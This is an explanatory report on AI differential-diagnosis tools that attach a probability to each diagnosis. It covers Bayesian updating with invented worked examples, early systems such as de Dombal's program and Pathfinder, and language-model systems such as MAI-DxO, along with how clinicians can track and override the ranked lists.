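# AI differential diagnosis lists with a probability for each diagnosis, and whether clinicians can follow and override them

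## What a ranked diagnosis list shows

A differential diagnosis is the set of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually ordered by likelihood. Findings are whatever a clinician learns about the patient, including symptoms, past illnesses, and examination and test results. Clinicians keep these lists in their heads or in the notes, and computer programs have helped draw them up for decades. Many newer programs use a language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next and can therefore answer typed questions. Some tools, old and new, attach a number to each diagnosis ("pneumonia, 40%") and revise the numbers as findings arrive. In this report, the diagnosis list is the ranked differential diagnosis on the screen, and the stated probability is the number beside a diagnosis.

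To use a ranked diagnosis list well, a clinician has to follow the probabilities as they change and notice when to overrule them. Both depend on what the screen shows.

### Why clinicians keep several diagnoses open

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a repeated process in which a clinician gathers information, interprets it, and settles on a working diagnosis, then repeats these steps if something doesn't fit. The working diagnosis may be one condition or a list of possible conditions, called a differential diagnosis. The list tends to start broad and then narrow. Once one or two candidates remain, the clinician checks whether the leading one explains the symptoms and signs and is consistent with the patient's risk factors.

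Early findings often fit many diseases, and diseases do not always look typical. An older patient having a heart attack, for example, may have fatigue and confusion but no chest pain. A diagnosis may also stay on the list because it is dangerous. Prompt treatment of a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) or an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) can do so much good that even a small probability justifies a test. Physicians' first three diagnoses included the right one only 29% to 83% of the time, according to The Hospitalist's *An elderly woman with ‘heart failure’*.

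Premature closure means reaching a diagnosis and then no longer considering reasonable alternatives. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors, 33 of them fatal, and found that premature closure was the most common cause. Lack of knowledge was an uncommon cause. The errors were found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, so the study doesn't show how often they happen in ordinary practice, and most cases had several causes. Still, the finding suggests that many of these doctors knew enough to reach the right diagnosis but had stopped looking for it.

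*From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) describes a 44-year-old man who came to hospital with a headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, a biopsy suggested vasculitis (inflamed blood vessels), and his doctors made that their provisional diagnosis. He felt better on steroids, but steroids also relieve the swelling around brain tumors, so his improvement was weak evidence for vasculitis. His scans kept getting worse, and four months after he first came in, a second biopsy showed an aggressive brain tumor. A later review found that his doctors had gradually come to think and write about the provisional diagnosis as if it were certain, although the new evidence pointed against it.

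Newman-Toker proposed grading the certainty of every diagnosis, either as a percentage or in words with fixed ranges, such as "likely" for 51–75% and "probable" for 76–90%. *Evaluation of User Interface and Workflow Design*, a 2013 account of a decision aid for bedside nurses, argues that prompting staff to check all possible diagnoses should counter premature closure, and that a probability estimate should counter anchoring, the habit of sticking to a first impression. Experiments are needed to find out whether clinicians respond as the designers hoped.

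A grade of certainty helps only if it changes with the evidence. Bayes' rule is the formula for updating the probability of a diagnosis before a new finding (the prior probability) to its probability afterwards (the posterior probability). The posterior then becomes the prior for the next finding. In the vasculitis case, each worsening scan should have lowered the probability of vasculitis, but nobody was tracking it.

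### Order, number and record

A display can offer an order, a number for each diagnosis, and a record of how the numbers changed. Many tools offer only some of these. Take an invented patient, a 54-year-old woman with sudden breathlessness and a sharp pain when she breathes in. A nurse enters these findings at 14:00. At 14:10 a doctor adds a swollen left calf, and an equally invented tool shows this:

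| Place | Diagnosis | Stated probability | Change at 14:10, after "swollen left calf" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pulmonary embolism | 50% | up from 20% |
| 2 | Pneumonia | 25% | down from 40% |
| 3 | Strained chest wall | 10% | down from 16% |
| 4 | Pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) | 5% | down from 8% |
| – | Anything else | 10% | down from 16% |

With the two right-hand columns covered, the doctor sees only that embolism ranks first and pneumonia second. The order would be the same if their probabilities were 90% and 4% or 31% and 30%. The numbers put embolism at 50%, far above the level at which most doctors would order a scan, and leave a 10% chance that the correct diagnosis is not on the list.

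The last column shows how the probabilities changed. Embolism stood at 20% until someone entered the calf finding, so the case for it now depends heavily on that one observation. A colleague who takes over at 14:15 and sees only the 50% cannot know this. The column also shows the effect of keeping the total at 100%, which is that when one diagnosis rises, the others must fall. Pneumonia fell by 15 points for this reason, although the drop can look like an error because nobody found anything against it.

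Researchers can score a list using only its order. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k entries, so top-1 accuracy counts only the first entry and top-5 accuracy counts the first five. The cases are often vignettes, which are written cases that stand in for real patients. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a vignette about a 61-year-old man with ringing in the ears, worsening hearing, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes. The correct diagnosis is Cogan syndrome, a rare inflammatory disease.

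*Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) tested the three tools on 60 vignettes in August 2025. ChatGPT-5 Thinking was a general-purpose language model, and the other two were medical tools that combine a language model with a search of medical sources. OpenEvidence ranked the right diagnosis first in 35% of cases, ChatGPT-5 Thinking in 27% and Prof. Valmed in 23%, but none of the pairwise differences were statistically significant. The tools included the right diagnosis in their top five in 52% to 58% of cases. The gap between these two measures is more informative than the differences between tools, because it means that in roughly a fifth to a third of cases the right diagnosis was on the list but not at the top. The outcome would then depend on how far down the clinician reads and how seriously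 they take the lower entries.

Reported accuracy depends heavily on which cases are tested and how many of the top-ranked diagnoses are counted. Isabel Healthcare's product page, *Isabel DDx Companion*, advertises 96% accuracy for the top ten diagnoses from Isabel, its long-established diagnosis tool. But Kremer and colleagues report that Isabel put the correct diagnosis first less often than OpenEvidence or Prof. Valmed did on the same 60 rheumatology vignettes.

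### What current tools display

DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital first released in 1986, produces a ranked list of diseases from the findings a user enters. For each disease, it shows why the disease deserves consideration, what further information would help, and which of the findings would be unusual for it. The hospital doesn't mention the program displaying a probability. For each pairing of a disease with a finding, the program's knowledge base does hold one number for how often the finding occurs in the disease and another for how strongly it suggests the disease. But it records how common each disease is using only four grades, from "very common" to "very rare", which are so coarse that they could hardly support a percentage.

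Isabel adds a colored "likelihood bar" to its ranking and marks diseases that could do severe harm if missed with red flags, so the reader can also sort the list by danger.

Red Robin, a tool from Visiba Care, interviews patients by automated chat before they see a clinician. It calculates a probability from 0% to 100% for each diagnosis, based on how common the disease is in people like the patient and how well it explains the symptoms. The clinician sees dots that stand for five grades, from "Very likely" down to "Not likely, but should be taken into account". Visiba Care's explanation of the dots gives no cut-offs, so a reader cannot convert "Quite likely" to a percentage or tell how close a diagnosis is to the next grade. Red Robin also produces the list before any examination or laboratory test.

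Ada is a symptom checker for the general public, and users can share their report with a clinician. Ada Health's *Ada Assess Instructions for Use* specifies a list of the most likely conditions with an estimated likelihood for each, but not whether the estimate appears as a word or a number. The report lists the findings the patient confirmed and those they denied, so a clinician can check the input. The instructions warn that the patient may have a condition not on the list.

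With tools built on language models, the display depends on the question. Prof. Valmed was the first AI tool for clinical decision support certified in Europe as a class IIb (medium- to high-risk) medical device, according to VDE's *Medical co-pilot* (2025), a press release from the German technology association that helped with the approval. Users type questions, and the tool replies in prose with references. In the rheumatology test, all three tools gave a probability for each diagnosis because the researchers' prompt asked for one. If two doctors use the same tool for the same patient, one may therefore see a paragraph and the other a ranked list with percentages.

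Pathfinder, described in Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991), is one of the oldest of these examples and has the fullest display of numbers. The program helped pathologists identify more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes under the microscope. One window listed the features the pathologist had entered, and the window next to it listed the diseases in order of probability, updated with each new feature. On request, the program also suggested which feature to look at next, weighing how informative it would be against the cost of observing it. In Heckerman's example, four features cut the list down to a single disease. But each revised list replaced the previous one, so a pathologist had to remember the earlier list to see what a new feature had changed.

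Current products do not obviously improve on this. The makers' descriptions of DXplain, Isabel, Red Robin and Ada do not mention a record of how the list changed after each finding, and neither does VDE's account of Prof. Valmed.

### Two meanings of "interpretable"

People who call a diagnostic tool interpretable may mean that its output is easy to read or that the output accurately shows how the tool reached its result, and a tool can have either property without the other.

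Isabel's bar is quick to read, but it does not show how probable a diagnosis is. According to Isabel Healthcare, it reflects a "relevance match" between the terms the user typed and the terms in a database of disease descriptions. A rare disease can match the patient's complaint closely and still be improbable. Pathfinder's reasoning could be inspected in full, but it used about 14,000 figures, each supplied by an expert, which were too many for a pathologist to read through while examining a slide.

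Language models make the two meanings especially easy to confuse. A doctor can ask one why it ranks embolism first and get a clear, sensible paragraph that cites the patient's calf. The model produces that paragraph the same way it produces all its other text, and the paragraph's clarity is not evidence that the calf changed the probability. Mitchell Feldman, a physician at the laboratory that developed DXplain, similarly credits older diagnostic systems with "explanatory capabilities" and language models with "linguistic" ones in Mass General Brigham's *Traditional diagnostic decision support systems outperform generative AI*, and hopes to combine them. The laboratory has an interest in the comparison, but the distinction is fair.

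### Tracking and override

Tracking means seeing which finding changed the probability of which diagnosis, by how much, and when. It requires less than a full explanation. The doctor in the invented example can track the jump from 20% to 50% without knowing why the calf finding added 30 points rather than 10, but she needs an accurate record of the change.

An override is a clinician's decision to depart from the list or to change what lies behind it. It can take several forms, which the same doctor could use as follows:

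- She reorders the list, moving pneumonia above embolism because the patient has been coughing for a week.
- She adds aortic dissection, which the tool left out.
- She removes the strained chest wall, because pressing on the ribs causes no pain.
- She rejects embolism, the leading diagnosis, and goes by her own judgment.
- She corrects the information. The calf has been swollen since an operation ten years ago, so she withdraws it as a new finding and the tool recalculates.

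Correcting the information about the calf changes every number on the list, so embolism drops back to 20% and pneumonia returns to the top. This kind of override also depends most on the doctor following how the tool reached its result, because the doctor has to realize that the result depended on the calf finding. The effect of removing a diagnosis depends on the tool's design. If the tool divides the 10% for the chest-wall diagnosis among the remaining diagnoses in proportion to their probabilities, embolism rises to about 56% without any new evidence for it.

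The software does not record many overrides, because the doctor writes a different diagnosis in the notes instead. Visiba Care asks clinicians to submit the correct diagnosis code after seeing the patient. This code would show whether the clinician disagreed with the software, but not why.

The opposite failure is automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the uncritical acceptance of automated output" and treats it as a risk to patients. But a high number of overrides doesn't prove safety, because a doctor can also overrule a list that was right.

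How easily clinicians can override a diagnosis depends partly on the software. MedPage Today reported in September 2026 on a randomized trial of Prof. Valmed with 82 physicians. More than 80% of those asked about the tool said they would use it again, but only 36% said it was easy to fix mistakes when using it. Those mistakes may include the doctors' own as well as the tool's.

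## How Bayes' rule updates each diagnosis

In the invented display above, a swollen calf raised the probability of pulmonary embolism from 20% to 50%. Bayes' rule is the oldest way to compute such a change and the easiest to check, because anyone with the inputs can redo the arithmetic. The inputs are the prior probability of each diagnosis and the likelihood of the new finding under each diagnosis, which is how often the finding occurs in patients with that disease.

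### The rule, worked through

For a list of diagnoses, the rule is:

P(d | e) = P(e | d) × P(d) / Σ P(e | d′) × P(d′)

Here d is one diagnosis and e is the new finding. P(d) is the prior probability, P(e | d) is the likelihood, and P(d | e) is the posterior probability. The sum in the denominator covers every diagnosis on the list, including d. The tool multiplies each prior by its likelihood, adds up the products, and divides each product by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1 (100%).

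In another example with invented numbers, a breathless patient has a clear chest X-ray. Her D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of broken-down clot, then comes back raised.

| Diagnosis | Prior | Likelihood of a clear X-ray | After the X-ray | Likelihood of a raised D-dimer | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
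| Heart failure | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

For the X-ray, the four products are 0.05, 0.08, 0.025 and 0.025, which add up to 0.18. The probability of embolism is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Only 40% of embolism patients in this example have a clear X-ray, but the finding more than doubles the probability of embolism because it is four times as common in embolism as in pneumonia or heart failure. The D-dimer changes the list less because nearly all embolism patients have a raised result, but so do most pneumonia patients.

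Suppose a radiologist rereads the X-ray and decides the first reading was wrong. The tool withdraws the finding and recalculates from the priors with the D-dimer alone. The probability of embolism falls from 0.59 to 0.29, and pneumonia becomes the most likely diagnosis at 0.46. If the doctor then enters the X-ray as abnormal, the probability of embolism falls to 0.22. This kind of override is easy to build into a Bayesian tool because each finding is a separate factor that the tool can remove from the calculation.

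If a finding is given a likelihood of exactly zero for some disease, observing it reduces that disease's probability to zero, and no later finding can raise it. Heckerman reports that an early version of Pathfinder, the lymph-node program, got more than 10% of cases wrong in preliminary tests because its expert had put zero where he should have put a very small number, so one unusual feature was enough to rule out the correct disease.

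### Odds and likelihood ratios

The same rule has a shorter form for a single disease:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability of having a disease divided by the probability of not having it, so a probability of 0.20 becomes odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the finding occurs with the disease than without it. In the example, 40% of patients with embolism have a clear X-ray, compared with 12.5% of those without it (the average over the other three rows, weighted by their priors), so the likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.125, or 3.2. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of 0.8, or a probability of 0.44, as before.

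A doctor can do this on paper, but "without the disease" covers a mixture of other diseases that changes as findings arrive. The likelihood ratio of a raised D-dimer for embolism rises from 1.63 before the X-ray to 1.81 after it, because pneumonia and heart failure, which also often raise the D-dimer, make up a smaller share of that mixture. A program that kept using 1.63 would give embolism a probability of 0.57 instead of 0.59.

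The gap is small here, but it can grow over many findings. In a 1988 experiment, Heckerman compared three ways of combining findings in Pathfinder (*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, posted online in 2013). One method multiplied fixed likelihood ratios, which requires findings to be independent both among patients with the disease and among those without it. The ordinary rule for several diagnoses assumes independence only among patients with the same disease, and it was more accurate than either alternative.

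Comparing two named diseases avoids the mixture. The odds of embolism against pneumonia start at 0.4. The X-ray result multiplies them by 4 and the D-dimer result by 1.58, which gives about 2.5. These multipliers are the same whichever result arrives first.

The order of the findings changes how many percentage points each one adds, but not the final list. If the X-ray comes first, it adds 24 points to embolism and the D-dimer adds 15. If the D-dimer comes first, it adds 9 points and the X-ray adds 30. A column of changes like the one in the earlier display therefore correctly records how the displayed probabilities moved, but doesn't measure how strong each finding is. A likelihood ratio between the two leading diagnoses would be a better measure.

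### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihoods in this way assumes that the findings are conditionally independent, meaning that among patients with the same disease, knowing one finding does not help predict another. Heckerman calls a program "simple Bayes" if it makes this assumption about every finding and also assumes that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases.

Suppose the tool receives the patient's D-dimer result twice, once from the laboratory and once from a referral letter that quotes it. Simple Bayes counts it as two independent findings and raises the probability of embolism from 0.59 to 0.71, although the second copy adds no new information. A third copy would raise it to 0.80.

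Software can catch exact duplicates, but related findings are harder to detect. Fever, a high white-cell count and a raised inflammation marker may all come from one inflamed lung, yet simple Bayes counts each as independent evidence. The leading diagnosis often stays the same, but its probability is too high, so a doctor may stop looking for alternatives too soon.

Researchers had noticed the problem by the 1970s. According to Heckerman, one group showed that a simple Bayes program became markedly less accurate as they gave it more features, and traced the decline to findings that were not independent. Another group showed that the independence assumption could be unrealistic even for small sets of diseases.

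A Bayesian network represents such dependence as a diagram in which each disease or finding is a point, with arrows from each point to those it directly affects. Each point has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the points whose arrows lead to it. With two related findings, the network replaces P(e₁ | d) × P(e₂ | d) with P(e₁ | d) × P(e₂ | e₁, d). The last term is the likelihood of the second finding in patients who have both the disease and the first finding.

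For a D-dimer copied from a letter, that likelihood is 1 under every diagnosis, so the list doesn't change. A new blood sample the next day would add a little information. If a second raised result follows the first in 98% of patients with embolism, 90% of those with pneumonia or heart failure and 80% of other patients, the probability of embolism rises from 0.59 to 0.62.

### Diseases off the list, and two at once

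Bayes' rule divides the whole 100% among the listed diagnoses even if all of them are wrong. Suppose that, before the breathless patient has her tests, a nurse finds very different blood pressures in her two arms, which can be a sign of aortic dissection. Suppose also that this happens in 2% of patients with pneumonia or heart failure, 1% of those with embolism, and 30% of those in the "other" row. The probability of "other" then rises from 0.05 to 0.47, which is a reason for the doctor to consider diagnoses that aren't on the list. Without that row, the probability of pneumonia would rise from 0.53 to 0.59, even though hardly any pneumonia patients have this finding.

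The "other" row is useful but hard to fill in. Its likelihoods depend on which unlisted diseases the designer has in mind. It also lumps many diseases together, which can create dependence between findings. Heckerman gives an example with only two forms of necrotizing lymphadenitis, a disease that inflames the lymph nodes. One form always involves dead tissue, and the other never involves large numbers of plasma cells, a type of immune cell. A sample with many plasma cells and no dead tissue rules out both forms, but a program that treats them as one disease with independent findings would keep the disease on the list.

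The calculation also assumes that the patient has only one disease. If an older patient with heart failure catches pneumonia, simple Bayes treats the two diseases as mutually exclusive, so evidence for pneumonia lowers the probability of heart failure even though she has both. Heckerman notes that patients on internal medicine wards often have four or five diseases at once.

A Bayesian network can deal with this by giving each disease its own node, marked present or absent. The probabilities then don't have to add up to 100%, so pneumonia and heart failure can both be 80% likely. But the table of probabilities for a symptom grows quickly with the number of diseases that can cause it. If ten diseases can each cause breathlessness, the table has to cover 1,024 combinations of diseases.

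Designers often use a shortcut called the noisy-OR. It assumes that each disease has its own separate chance of causing the finding, so the finding is absent only if every disease that is present fails to cause it. If pneumonia causes breathlessness in 70% of cases and heart failure in 60%, and nothing else does, the probability that a patient with both is breathless is 1 − (0.3 × 0.4), or 0.88. For ten diseases, designers then need only eleven numbers, one for each disease and one for breathlessness from any other cause.

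### The first programs

*Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959) describes how logic, probability and the value of different outcomes could help explain how physicians reason. A later commentary, *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, ranks it as the most important article on the subject from before 1960. The commentary also notes that computers of the time ran jobs in batches, so a program could take in a complete medical record and return an answer but could not exchange questions and answers with a doctor.

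In *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Gorry (1967) describes an interactive program that chose tests for the user to perform. Users adapted this general program to a field of medicine by supplying information from past cases. In a commentary on the version Gorry published with Octo Barnett, Borst divides the program into a store of probabilities linking signs and symptoms, a part that applied Bayes' rule to them, and a part that selected the next test.

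The new idea in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) was a program that weighed the risk of making a diagnosis now against the cost of another test and the value of what it might reveal. A program can do this because Bayes' rule lets it calculate the effect of each possible result in advance. In the example, the denominator, 0.18, is also the probability that the X-ray will be clear. The test therefore has an 18% chance of raising the probability of embolism from 0.20 to 0.44, and an 82% chance of lowering it to 0.15. If neither result would change what the doctor does next, the X-ray is not worth ordering to investigate embolism.

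### De Dombal's program for abdominal pain

The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds built the best-tested of these early programs. It applied simple Bayes to sudden abdominal pain, calculating probabilities for seven conditions. According to the commentary *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, they chose this problem because it was common and had few possible causes, and because doctors usually diagnosed it from symptoms and physical signs, with surgery confirming the answer.

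In 1971 the Leeds team entered findings from 304 patients into its program. Registrars, hospital doctors with several years' experience, had collected the findings. The program's leading diagnosis was correct in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician to see each patient, who did not see the program's answer. The team counted the eight patients whose conditions were outside the program's list as failures of the program.

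Those results led to a much larger trial. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) followed 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight British centres. The program compared each new patient with data on 6,000 earlier patients from 13 countries. The first doctor to see the patient made the correct diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the centres introduced the program and in 65.3% afterwards. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

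The program came with a structured form for recording the history and examination, and four of the centres tried to separate the effect of the form from that of the program. Doctors who used only the form improved from 45.7% to 56.7%, and those who also had the computer reached 64.8%. More than half of the gain therefore came with the form, which made doctors ask the same questions every time. Every hospital where doctors also received feedback on their own results averaged at least 68%.

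This was a before-and-after comparison, and other things may have changed along with the program. Part of the improvement also came from doctors giving a diagnosis more often. Adams and colleagues counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the first doctor gave no diagnosis in 14% of cases before the trial but only 2% during it.

The program itself was much less accurate than it had been in 1971. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 68.2% of the cases in which doctors used it and the outcome was known. Doctors had not run the cases they thought obvious, but adding those raised the figure only to just over 70%. Adams and colleagues thought the drop understandable, because registrars had collected the findings in the original Leeds studies and more junior doctors did so in the new trial. This is plausible, since Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities for whatever findings the doctor enters,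 even if the doctor has missed a tender spot.

Sutton (1989) concluded in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* that programs using Bayes' formula had "no useful role" in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. In 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals, clinicians were correct 65% of the time, compared with 48% to 59% for the abdominal pain program and 56% to 62% for an amended version.

Sutton compared the program with clinicians, whereas Adams and colleagues compared doctors before and after they received a package that included the program. A program less accurate than its users could still help by prompting them to take a fuller history or reconsider a diagnosis. But Sutton's figures make it harder to credit the probabilities with much of the improvement in the earlier trial, especially since the form did so well without them.

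### Pathfinder

The Pathfinder project tested the Bayesian network in practice. It began in 1983 with a version that had no probabilities and asked for features in a fixed order. The third version used simple Bayes, and the fourth used a network. Bharat Nathwani, a specialist in lymph-node disease, supplied the probabilities for both, so comparing them shows fairly directly how much it helped to model dependence between features.

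Findings in this field often depend on each other. In certain diseases, for example, seeing many follicles (rounded clusters of immune cells) makes it much more likely that the channels between them are damaged or gone. Simple Bayes would count these as two independent clues.

Representing such links raised the number of probabilities the program required from 16,620 to 74,854. Nathwani avoided most of the extra work by grouping, for each feature, the diseases in which it was equally common, and giving one set of probabilities for each group. He then had to give only about 14,000 probabilities, which took about 39 hours, roughly as long as for the simpler version. Drawing the network took another 35 hours.

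Heckerman compared the two versions on 53 cases that other pathologists had sent to Nathwani for advice. A pathologist with less experience in the field examined the slides and entered what she saw into both versions. Nathwani then rated from 0 to 10 how well each set of probabilities matched his own judgment based on the features she had entered, without knowing which version had produced it. Simple Bayes averaged 7.99 and the network 8.94. Given the consequences of each possible mistake, the best diagnosis to act on was the same under simple Bayes as under Nathwani's own probabilities in 47 cases, and the same under the network in 50.

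An obvious weakness of the test is that its standard of correctness was the judgment of Nathwani, who had supplied the numbers. The reasons for the improvement are also less simple than the theory suggests. The network did clearly better in 12 cases, but dependence between the entered features directly explained only three. In another five, the benefit was indirect, because breaking a question down into related features had helped Nathwani give better numbers.

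Pathfinder could also show why it recommended checking a particular feature next. In one example, the two leading diagnoses were early AIDS and florid follicular hyperplasia, a benign overgrowth of lymph tissue, and the program recommended looking for monocytoid cells, a type of immune cell. Before going back to the microscope, the pathologist could see on a bar chart that the absence of these cells would shift the odds almost tenfold toward the benign disease, while their presence would shift the odds more than a hundredfold toward AIDS. The chart compared only two diseases, but the team also built a version that compared two groups of diseases.

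Heckerman did not let the program choose a diagnosis when several remained possible. The choice depends on the probabilities and on how bad each mistake would be for the patient, which varies from patient to patient.

### Why few clinicians used these systems

The simplest reason is the work involved. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, doctors encouraged to use the computer did so themselves in only 44.5% of cases, and research assistants ran it for them in another 29.6%. Three in ten users who answered a survey said the system took too much time when they were busy. Almost none objected to it on principle, and 94% wanted it more widely available, so hostility to computers does not explain much.

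The programs were also laborious to build. J. Barclay Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, attributes the main difficulty to a lack of data for estimating the priors and likelihoods accurately. Hospitals rarely count how often each finding occurs in each disease, and counts from one hospital may not apply to patients at another. Developers could instead ask an expert to estimate the numbers, as Pathfinder's developers did, and some recent systems use estimates from a language model.

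Many researchers had lost patience with probability by the early 1970s. In his foreword to Heckerman's book, Edward Shortliffe, who had helped to develop a well-known program called Mycin, recalls four objections:

- Independence between findings was a false assumption that seemed unavoidable in practice.
- Experts would have to estimate too many probabilities.
- Large tables of probabilities were hard to revise once they existed.
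- Exact calculations took too much computing.

Mycin, which gave advice on bacterial infections, and Internist-1, which covered internal medicine, used their own scoring systems instead of Bayes' rule. These allowed larger programs, but nobody could say exactly what a score meant. Heckerman later showed that Mycin's scores could involve even stronger assumptions about independence than simple Bayes.

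Developers of diagnostic systems returned to probability in the 1980s, using Bayesian networks. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes Pathfinder as one of a growing number of systems built on probability and decision theory. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (2016), an early-1990s paper that went online much later, reports that practicing pathologists and trainees were using a commercial version called Intellipath.

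But the program covered only the lymph nodes, and some updates were slow. Most took less than a second, but a few features belonged to such a large group of dependent findings that a new list could take almost 20 minutes. The pathologist also still had to recognize the features. In a separate study, Heckerman judged the network and simple Bayes against the patient's true disease and found that a non-specialist's mistakes in reading the slides completely hid the difference between them.

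## How language models build and revise the list

A language model can list possible diagnoses for almost any complaint because it learned from text that links findings to diseases. It doesn't need the thousands of expert estimates that Pathfinder did. It also writes percentages when prompted for them, but generating text doesn't require it to calculate them by multiplying a prior by a likelihood.

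Some developers tell the model to do Bayesian updating and use whatever probabilities it writes. Others ask the model only for the inputs and calculate the probabilities with ordinary code. For the breathless patient whose clear chest X-ray raised the probability of embolism from 20% to 44%, a model that writes its own probabilities might give 44%, or it might give 70%. If code does the calculation, the model estimates only how often each disease leaves the X-ray clear, and the same estimates always give 44%. A doctor who thinks the estimate for embolism is too high can change it and see the new probabilities. If the model writes the probabilities itself, she has no such estimate to change and can only ask for a revised answer.

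### Microsoft's simulated panel

MAI-DxO, short for Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, relies on numbers that the model writes. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how a single language model plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, with a probability for each, and updates it "in a Bayesian manner" after every finding.
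- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best separate the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would serve as well, and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the names of the tests are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

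After a structured debate, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. It may commit only if its certainty exceeds a threshold. If it asks questions or orders tests, Dr. Hypothesis uses the answers or results to revise the list, and the next round starts. In one version, the system also estimates the cost of the proposed tests, and the panel can cancel them.

The phrase "in a Bayesian manner" is an instruction to the model, and Nori and colleagues do not describe a separate calculation of the percentages. The model also judges its own certainty, so an overconfident model would stop too early. A list with room for three diagnoses has no obvious place for an "anything else" row.

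Microsoft's team tested the system on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them for teaching and picks them partly for their difficulty. The player, either a doctor or a program, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A language model called the "gatekeeper" holds the full case and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test wasn't relevant. Physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Another model scores the final diagnosis from one to five, and four or above counts as correct. Each visit costs $300, and each test costs what a large American health system charges for it.

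The 2025 results, with OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, were as follows:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians, without reference sources | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases. Most of the accuracy came from o3 itself. Adding a single panel without a budget raised accuracy by about three percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and cut the cost by 40%. Weaker models gained more from the panel.

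One case shows how an explicit list can help. A patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 settled on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility that the patient had taken a poison in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

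### What changed in the published version

The journal *Science* published the peer-reviewed version on October 22, 2026. Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that MAI-DxO was 83% accurate on the 304 cases, compared with 22% for general physicians without reference sources and 36% for those who could use textbooks and web searches. Microsoft's researchers had claimed in 2025 that it was four times as accurate as doctors. It was 2.3 times as accurate as the doctors who could look things up, which matches the "more than twice as accurate" in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

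The main difference is the comparison group. In the earlier test, the team banned search engines because doctors could have found the published cases online. That was reasonable, but it also took away tools doctors use every day.

The change in the system's own score is harder to interpret. The 2025 headline of 80% came from a version with a budget, and the 85.5% from several panels combined, all using o3. The later tests covered models from several companies, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. Neither 박 nor IT之家 names the model and settings behind the 83%, so the figure doesn't show that the system got worse. IT之家 reports that much of the improvement in diagnosis came from stronger underlying models, with the panel adding to it, as the o3 results had suggested.

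박 reports that the new study also covers emergency patients, for whom the system was right in 80% of cases and physicians in 47%. Nori and colleagues had themselves objected that teaching cases are unlike everyday ones and include no healthy patients, so the test could not measure false alarms. The emergency cases partly meet that objection, but they come from hospital records that Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe on the benchmark's website, *SDBench*, as "closer in form to discharge summaries". Hospital staff write discharge summaries at the end of a stay, when they know much more than they did when the patient arrived. The doctors in the comparison were also generalists, whereas specialists or teams would handle many of the hardest cases in practice. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

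A more basic limit for clinicians who want to follow the list is that the benchmark scores only the final diagnosis and the cost. Dr. Hypothesis could give badly wrong percentages in every round, and the panel could still get full marks if its final diagnosis was right.

### MedClarify's separate update

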